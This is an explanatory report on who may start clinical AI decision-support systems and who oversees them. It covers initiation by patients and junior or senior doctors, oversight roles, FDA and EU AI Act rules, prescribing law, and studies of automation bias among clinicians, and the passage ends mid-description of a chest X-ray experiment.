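# Who may start clinical AI decision support, and who oversees it

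## Starting a clinical AI system and overseeing it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to help someone, usually a clinician, make a decision about care. The definition in *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, also covers tools for patients and caregivers. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first computer versions to the 1970s and separates systems that apply if-then rules from those that rely on machine learning or other statistical pattern recognition. The latter were not yet widely used in 2020. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of US physicians reported using AI in their work, roughly double the 2023 share, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. A hospital or clinic that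 adopts an AI system for advice on diagnosis or treatment has to decide who may ask it about a patient and who must review the answer before anyone acts on it.

A clinical AI system might recommend raising a patient's daily insulin from 20 to 24 units. The patient could request this recommendation at home after entering that morning's blood sugar, a junior doctor could request it while covering the wards at three in the morning, or a consultant (a senior specialist in Britain) could request it on the ward round with the chart open. All three would get the same number, but they would have different knowledge to check it against. The patient knows whether she ate dinner and took last night's dose, but probably doesn't know that failing kidneys lower the amount of insulin a body needs. The junior doctor has the patient's record but less experience than the consultant, and may have no one available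 to ask.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* gives rough figures for the difference between junior and senior doctors. In a simulation, it compared an AI system with 15 physicians who chose insulin doses for the same 40 patients. The AI's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 units for physicians with one to three years of experience and 0.95 for those with eight to twenty years. On those averages, a junior who replaced every AI dose with their own would have made the dosing slightly worse, and a senior slightly better. But the differences are fractions of a unit, each group had five doctors, and averages don't show the rare large errors that checking is meant to stop.

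That study separated junior from senior clinicians by years in practice. Elsewhere in this report, a junior clinician is one in training or early practice who works under supervision, and a senior clinician is one qualified to decide independently in the specialty and to supervise others.

### Three ways a system starts

Initiation is the act that makes the system produce a recommendation for a particular patient. Software designers call the event that prompts it a trigger, and *Beyond the threshold* gives prescribing a drug as an example.

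Some clinical decision support starts automatically. NHS England's guide to clinical decision support describes an alert at Cambridge University Hospitals that fires when a patient's observations meet the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prompts then take staff through the tests and antibiotics. Staff at the bedside don't request this advice, but someone has to choose the criteria that trigger it. According to the guide, up to 95% of alerts are inconsequential when thresholds are poorly set, and staff sometimes ignore them.

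A clinician can also ask the system a question. Informatics writers call this "passive" CDS and the automatic kind "active". The terms are confusing because the clinician does more in the passive kind. The argument for automatic triggers, given in *Genomic Information for Clinicians in the Electronic Health Record*, is that clinicians will not always know they need information.

The patient can also start the system. Insulia, a French phone app, calculates a dose of basal insulin (the long-acting background dose) when the patient requests one. It uses data the patient enters and targets the physician has set, according to *The Effectiveness of an App (Insulia) in Recommending Basal Insulin Doses* (Nevoret, Gervaise and colleagues, 2023). In a Stanford trial reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and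 colleagues, 2023), patients spoke a set phrase to a smart speaker each day, reported their readings, and heard a dose at the end of a conversation of about two minutes.

A clinician who oversees a system did not necessarily start it. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an insulin system in three Chinese hospitals. The software automatically calculated each patient's doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians then confirmed them on their morning rounds. Although the physicians' involvement resembles the consultant's case above, they did not start the calculation.

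Unsupervised initiation means that a user starts the system and can act on its output without a qualified person assigned to check it first. The Stanford patients did this every day. A junior doctor working at night also does this if the hospital lets them treat patients on the system's advice alone.

### Permissions that "access" runs together

Giving someone "access" to a CDS system can mean any of the following:

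- starting it for a particular patient
- seeing its output
- acting on the output, by injecting, prescribing or ordering a test
- approving the output so that someone else may act on it
- overriding it, that is, doing something different from what it recommends
- switching it off, for one patient or for everyone

Changing how the system works requires a further permission. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a US guide to certifying health record software, requires products to let a limited set of users, identified by role, configure the decision support. A doctor who responds to an alert may therefore be unable to change its threshold.

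In the Stanford trial, patients could start the system, hear its output and act on it. Their clinicians approved the dosing rules beforehand but not the individual doses. The clinicians could follow the data live on a web portal and change the rules there, and they did so for 4 of the 16 patients.

Of the permissions, the right to override is the one where practice most easily differs from policy. Patients at home inject their own insulin, so no policy can really stop them from overriding an app's suggested dose. Among Insulia users, 73.4% of injected doses agreed with the app's suggestion and about a quarter did not. Junior doctors may have the right to override an AI system but find it hard to use. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes that the AI diagnoses chest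 pain better than the average cardiologist. They suggest that overruling it may feel like overruling a senior colleague's advice over the phone.

Senior doctors also take on extra work and legal risk when they override an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the reasons, justify skipping a biopsy, and accept liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

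### Oversight roles

An oversight role is a defined duty to set limits for the system, review its output, take over a case, stop the system or audit it. Five such roles recur in clinical use.

| Role | What the person does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standing protocol | Sets rules within which the system may advise the patient without new approval | Before the first recommendation |
| Prior review | Approves, edits or rejects the output | Before it reaches the patient or anyone acts on it |
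| Later review | Checks all outputs or a sample | After someone has acted on them |
| Taking escalated cases | Takes over a case that needs more authority or expertise | When the case meets a set criterion, or a user asks for help |
| Institutional governance | Decides what to deploy, where and on what evidence; monitors it; withdraws it | Before launch and for as long as the system runs |

The Stanford trial shows how much a standing protocol can handle. The clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for fasting blood sugar and instructions for adjusting the dose. AI ran the conversation, while fixed rules from specialist societies' guidelines determined the dose. The rules also covered low blood sugar. Patients had 11 mild episodes, and the software lowered the dose each time without calling a clinician. The usual-care group had 10 such episodes, so the arrangement did no obvious harm,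 though 32 patients are too few to reveal an uncommon harm.

Prior review is harder to judge from outside. In the Chinese trial, physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. Their patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were set by senior endocrinologists, so most of the accepted advice was presumably sound. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the physicians would have stopped a dangerous dose. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reviewer who changes little may have an accurate system or may not be checking carefully. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the human may be the one who is wrong. The paper cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which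 human error accounted for nearly half of the mismatches between the AI and the human abstractors.

Later review works only if staff find errors while they can still correct them. Staff can correct a wrong billing code a week later, but they cannot withdraw a dose of insulin given the night before. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes a similar distinction, with audit afterward for administrative tasks and stronger control beforehand for diagnosis and treatment.

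Escalation, passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, offers little protection unless someone is available to receive the case. Sittig, Boxwala and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-centered clinical decision support challenges and opportunities identified from workflow execution models*, mapped who does what when patients send in readings from home, such as blood pressure. The readings keep arriving between visits and after working hours, and the first challenge on their list is having appropriately trained clinicians available to review them at those times.

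The institution using a clinical AI system is responsible for governing it. In England, digital safety standards require the organisation using the software to keep a hazard log, and a clinical safety officer signs off the safety case. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), adds a duty to notice when a system's performance drifts after launch. It rejects "Clinician checks output" as sufficient oversight because a clinician has so little information in any single encounter. The legal scholar Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, sees governance as divided among central reviewers such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the hospital, and the individual provider. Much of it falls to the provider, and a growing body of research finds that providers are poorly prepared for it.

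### Human in, on and out of the loop

Policy documents usually reduce these roles to three phrases. AMIA's one-page chart, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, compares them. With a human in the loop, a person approves the output before any action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

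A person who reviews a system's output before it is acted on is "in the loop", while one who reviews it later or handles escalated cases is "on the loop". Standing protocols and institutional governance can apply to both arrangements, and also to systems with the human "out of the loop". Such a system may still have a clinician who set its limits and a committee that can withdraw it.

Sources define these phrases differently, though. For Poursoltan and colleagues, on-the-loop oversight is asynchronous, meaning staff review flagged or selected cases after the AI has acted. AMIA's wording also covers a supervisor who watches live and could stop a dose, which someone reading the log the next morning could not do. Outside medicine, even the ranking differs. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of personnel software, treats human-in-the-loop as the lowest of three levels of oversight.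 It puts "human-in-command" at the top, where a person decides whether, when and how to use the AI.

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on whether the patient counts as that human. Poursoltan and colleagues restrict "human" to health system staff, so by their definitions the Stanford speaker had a human on the loop at most. But the patient heard every dose before injecting it, so someone who counted the patient could call the same arrangement human-in-the-loop. It is more useful to ask which person has which duty, and at what point.

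### Automation bias

Each of these roles depends on a person noticing when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, produces two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

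An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students use a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario contained one harmful prescription. When the software did not flag it and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the harmful one more often than when they had no alerts. The comparison with no alerts identifies the bias, since people also miss things without software. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and had built a drug reference into the system for checking them.

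Looking at more information does not always prevent automation bias. Lyell and colleagues cite human factors studies in which some people made commission errors even after viewing all the information they needed to spot the mistake, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A related problem is automation complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a summary funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns that patients are also susceptible to automation bias.

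### Why the person who starts the system matters

Whoever starts the system chooses the question it answers. Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor who opens a chest pain tool and so gets a ranking of the causes of chest pain. The tool gives a 76% likelihood to condition A, 13% to B, and 11% to eight others together. She treats for A, but the patient has one of the eight, and the treatment for A is dangerous in that condition. Even if the tool's percentages are exactly right, a doctor who always treats for A will be wrong with 24 of every 100 such patients.

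The person who starts the system often also supplies its data. In the Stanford trial, patients reported their glucose readings aloud, and a misremembered figure would have gone directly into the dose calculation. In the Chinese hospitals, the glucose meter uploaded its readings to the hospital's information system automatically.

The person who starts the system is often the first to see its answer, and may be the only one to see it before the injection. On a ward round, a nurse or pharmacist may still catch a wrong dose, but at home the patient has to check it.

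A system that runs only on request can also fail because nobody makes one. Of 484 people registered with Insulia for at least six months, 111 never calculated a dose or never recorded an injection. Letting only clinicians make the request also has a drawback, because they seldom see these patients. Patients in the Stanford speaker group averaged 7.3 dose changes over eight weeks, compared with 1.6 in usual care. The speaker group reached their target blood sugar in a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care patients had reached theirs by day 56.

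## What the law allows each kind of user

Few laws explicitly state whether a patient or a junior doctor may start a clinical AI system. Most of the relevant rules apply to the company that makes the software or the organisation that uses it. A hospital therefore has to determine which users the maker intended the software for, whom the hospital must appoint to oversee it, and who may sign any resulting prescription.

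### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for industry, lists four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them to be exempt:

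1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

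Criteria 1 and 2 concern the type of data the software analyses. For example, a single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Software that analyses the pattern is a device regardless of who uses it.

Criteria 3 and 4 both require the user to be a health care professional, so a function that is exempt for clinicians becomes a device when its maker offers it to patients. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software, intended for professionals, identifies the class of over-the-counter allergy drug likely to help a particular patient and lists the drugs in that class. A version that gave patients the same list would be a device, even though they can buy the drugs on their own.

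Device status does not bar patients from using software, but it subjects the manufacturer to the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Under its existing policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce those requirements for some patient software. If a hospital buys a product that is exempt because it is for clinicians and then opens it to patients, the exemption does not cover that use, and the FDA may never have reviewed the product.

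Some software functions are regulated as devices even if only clinicians use them. The FDA classes any software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sounds an alarm for staff. The Cambridge sepsis alert would therefore be a device in the United States, though only clinicians respond to it. In the FDA's list of examples, an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin is not exempt, both because the user is not a professional and because the decision is too urgent for anyone to review the basis of the advice.

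The FDA recommends that makers satisfy Criterion 4 by stating the intended user, the data the software needs, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's own data. The guidance gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, its users have enough time and training, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device because users can't see which information it took from the record, how the validation cases were distributed, or which variables led to the recommendation.

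Whether a product meets Criterion 4 depends on whether its maker gave professionals the means to review its advice, so it can pass even if a junior doctor on a night shift reviews none of it. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 version of this guidance with a revised one on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size.

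The largest change is to software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device because it gave one answer instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA oversight applies.

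Lawyers interpret this change differently. The law firm Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the software still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA is choosing not to act on the failure. The wording of the guidance supports this narrower reading. The difference matters to a hospital that builds a workflow around such a product, because the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

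The FDA treats risk scores in a similar way. In 2022 it considered any risk score for a specific disease a reason to regulate the software. The new guidance lists a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events among the functions the agency will not regulate, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

That 24-hour example reflects the agency's rule that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The 2022 guidance had placed most of this reasoning under Criterion 3. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this move didn't change the agency's overall approach, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, sorting patients with chronic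 low back pain into care pathways is acceptable, but doing the same for acute back pain after an injury is not. Estimating the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is acceptable, but predicting death during the operation is not. A recommendation that a ward team has to act on by the next morning falls somewhere between these extremes.

The version dated 29 January 2026 supersedes the one from 6 January, but policy on urgent software did not change. The earlier text still contained at least one statement that time-critical software fails Criterion 3, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA says in its revision note that it made a minor correction on two pages to delete a reference to time-critical decision-making, which appears to be that statement. The FDA's examples still describe sepsis alarms and stroke triage software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

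The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. It now considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a professional can review the advice. It reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly because they lack time to consider other information. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper. That paper is weak evidence, but automation bias is well documented in clinical software, including in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. However, that experiment did not test time pressure, so it does not support the FDA's claim about urgency.

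All of this is guidance on how the FDA interprets the law, but the four criteria themselves are in the statute and bind everyone.

### The FDA's proposed risk grid

The January guidance concentrates on tools for professionals. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images and can hold a conversation. In the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks directly how much the user's identity should matter. On its page for the paper, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

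*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes a grid for judging the risk of a software function. One axis is what the function does, with four levels: giving non-directive information, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the grid to the standard method of risk analysis for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases.

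The FDA's examples show that both axes matter. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event is non-directive information, the lowest step. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for strep throat may carry a different risk from starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust basal insulin is high.

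Three functions, two of them involving the increase from 20 to 24 units of insulin, could be placed like this:

| Function | What it does | Harm if the output is wrong | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app tells a patient to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash | Directs an action | Limited: the rash may last longer | Low |
| An app tells a patient at home to raise basal insulin from 20 to 24 units | Directs an action | Severe: blood sugar may fall dangerously low | High |
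| Hospital software writes an order for 24 units, which takes effect when a doctor approves it | Takes an action under supervision | Severe if the doctor approves it without checking | High, and one step further along the activity axis |

The first two placements follow the examples that Innolitics reports. The hospital order is not an FDA example, and its placement depends on how the software works. If the software only displayed the dose and the doctor wrote the order, the software would be directing an action, as the app does.

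The grid ranks the hospital software as more active than the app, even though only the hospital software has a doctor between it and the patient. The FDA is considering whether to treat functions that patients use as riskier, which would partly address this. Patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In Innolitics' account, that change would move a patient's app up the harm axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects the idea to Criterion 4, since both depend on whether the user knows enough to evaluate the advice independently.

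Makers can't easily avoid a high placement through careful wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees directing as a matter of degree. Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and move on to instructions, so the level of risk may change after the patient has started the system. A hospital that approves a chatbot for "information only" would need to check how its longer conversations end.

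The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) against presuming that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that risk depends on whether the output passes through adequate safeguards before it influences a decision, including whether anyone reviews it and how qualified that person is. The Chamber's members include device makers who would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the argument is sound, though it doesn't justify less concern about the insulin app, where the patient acts on the answer within minutes.

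The Chamber also complains that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a function on either axis, so two manufacturers could describe similar products differently. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out gaps that matter more to a hospital: the grid does not settle whether a function is a device at all, what evidence each region would require, or how it relates to the three existing device classes. The FDA's discussion paper also suggests possible ways to test a device's competence before sale and sample its outputs afterwards.

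More than 500 comments had come in, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance and that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. However, Innolitics classifies UpDoc, a conversational product cleared in December 2025, as using a large language model. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Until then, a hospital can use the grid to sort its own systems, but complying with it has no legal effect.

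### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

For "high-risk" systems, the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the organisation that uses the system as well as on its maker. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, and this covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act has no counterpart to the US exemption for professionals who can review the basis of the advice.

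Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. How much oversight the provider has to make possible depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

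Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. A provider could meet this requirement with a warning in the manual and still not change how overseers behave, since the warning that Lyell and colleagues gave their students did not prevent automation bias.

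The Act does not require a second person to check medical advice. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A hospital or national law can still require a consultant to countersign a junior doctor's AI-assisted decision.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people the support they need. A hospital would have trouble showing that it had met the oversight duty if its overseer had no time for the work or no power to stop the system.

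A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A hospital is a deployer, and so is a doctor who runs an independent practice. A junior doctor employed by the hospital normally uses the system under the hospital's authority, so the hospital must arrange oversight.

Patients who use an app for their own care at home fall under the personal-use exception. If a patient buys a dosing app directly, there may be no deployer, and so nobody whom Article 26 requires to assign an overseer. The provider's design duties under Article 14 still apply. When a clinic supplies the app and follows the readings, as the Stanford clinicians did through their web portal, the clinic looks much more like a deployer. The definition doesn't mention this arrangement, though, so a clinic that sends patients home with an AI system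 would be wise to assume the duty is its own and appoint an overseer.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new start date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. It gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses listed separately in the Act, including the triage of emergency patients. A hospital with an AI triage tool should therefore plan for the earlier date.

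Even the 2028 date is not certain. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules. The revision would move devices to another part of the Act's annex, and most of the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, would then no longer apply to them directly.

### Who may prescribe

The law is much stricter about who may prescribe what a system recommends than about who may start the system. Under US federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. The states decide which professions qualify, and many include nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors. European countries also restrict prescribing to specified professions, which vary by country. In Britain, they include nurses and pharmacists with an additional prescribing qualification.

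Software is not a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system count as one if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Utah has waived its own rules for a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions. Elsewhere, when an AI system recommends a new prescription drug, a licensed person has to issue the prescription, no matter who asked for the advice.

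The licensing rule creates a form of prior review for new drugs, but much less for changes to a drug the patient already takes. Under a standing protocol like the one in the Stanford trial, the dose can change repeatedly without a new prescription. The rule also doesn't cover advice to stop a drug, to wait before seeking care, or to buy something over the counter. A patient can follow such advice without a prescriber, and any of it can cause serious harm if it is wrong.

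### Where the rules are silent on seniority

The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Its examples include physicians, respiratory therapists and technologists. Rank and years of experience do not matter, so a first-year resident with a training licence qualifies just as a head of department does, while a medical student without a licence does not.

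The FDA does consider training, through the maker's description of the intended user. In several of its examples of exempt software, the agency assumes that this user has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. A maker could therefore design a product for cardiologists and explain its basis in terms that only a cardiologist would follow. The FDA's rules for makers would not prevent a hospital from then giving access to every resident, including those who may be unable to review the product's advice. The August discussion paper comes closer to addressing this by asking whether risk differs between specialists and generalists. However, that distinction does not separate trainees from experienced clinicians, because a generalist may have thirty years of experience and a trainee may already work in the right specialty.

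Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have "authority", the Act's closest term to seniority. A junior doctor who must phone a consultant before departing from a treatment plan arguably lacks the authority to override the system that produced the plan. This is an interpretation, since the Act sets no minimum grade. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Someone who starts a system but does not oversee it needs no particular competence under Article 26 beyond what the provider's instructions specify.

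Junior doctors have much the same legal power to prescribe as their supervisors. Residents in US hospitals prescribe under a training permit or a full licence, and newly qualified doctors in Britain prescribe for hospital patients from their first year. Hospitals add their own limits, such as reserving chemotherapy for senior staff. A hospital that wants a senior clinician to approve a junior's AI-assisted prescriptions usually has to write that rule itself.

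## How often clinicians follow wrong advice, by experience

A hospital that requires a senior clinician to approve a junior's AI-assisted prescriptions assumes that the senior will notice wrong advice more often. Experiments mostly support this, but the advantage is modest, and senior clinicians also follow a good deal of wrong advice. The apparent size of the advantage depends on how researchers measured it.

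### Comparing right, wrong and no advice

Researchers measure automation bias by comparing the decisions clinicians make when given right advice, wrong advice and no advice. The harm is how much wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with no advice, and the benefit is how much right advice raises it. Many experiments leave out the no-advice condition, so their results show only the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, which is the benefit and the harm added together.

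Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes an experiment with all three conditions, based on written case descriptions (vignettes). Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations, and fell by more than 11% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Without the baseline, readers would have seen only a gap of more than 15% between the two results and might have blamed all of it on the biased model.

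When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a junior doctor plans to give 20 units of insulin, the system recommends 24, and the doctor settles on 23. The weight of advice is (23 − 20) / (24 − 20) = 0.75, so the doctor moved three quarters of the way to the system's dose. A doctor who stayed at 20 would have a weight of 0, and one who switched to 24 would have a weight of 1. If the doctor had already planned to give 24, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers have to leave such cases out. They also need to record the planned dose before the doctor sees the advice.

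The weight doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change the dose. If 24 units was the correct dose, the doctor's error shrank from 4 units to 1. If the patient's failing kidneys made 20 the correct dose, the same change created an overdose of 3 units. A clinician with good judgement gives high weight to correct advice and low weight to wrong advice, but an average over both would hide this.

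Nobody can move three quarters of the way to a diagnosis, so for diagnoses researchers count changes of mind. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA, and could revise their own answer. The researchers calculated two rates:

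- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong switched to the AI's right answer. It was 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a physician who was right kept that answer although the AI was wrong. It was 64.6%, or 31 of 48.

The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. Most of the physicians were experienced, with 33 of the 46 having finished residency at least four years earlier. They still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. When physicians judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

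### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or rely on conventional resources. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

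| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of what that gap would have been if the groups had matched on the other factors in the model. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group somewhat stronger. The adjusted difference is larger here, which suggests that the group with the planted errors would have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice. The preprint's 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the two versions are compatible.

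Both versions probably understate how much reading a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score. The registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), was to compare scores across all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the adjusted drop on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the others, the drop among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

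By contrast, the trial's later scoring scale penalises a physician much more than the earlier one for accepting a planted wrong diagnosis. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the completed trial, lists 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 1 for a correct supporting finding. In the AEA entry, which dates from before the trial, the best diagnosis was worth only 2 points, the same as a fully correct finding.

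No group in this trial worked without AI, so the result shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial can't show whether training helps, because every participant had it. Training may have prevented some errors, but many remained. Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

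### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Pakistan trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. On this view, the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague would have done just as much damage, so there is no reason to call the effect automation bias. The trial can't test that claim because all of its wrong advice came from ChatGPT.

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to testing this. It gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician saw eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

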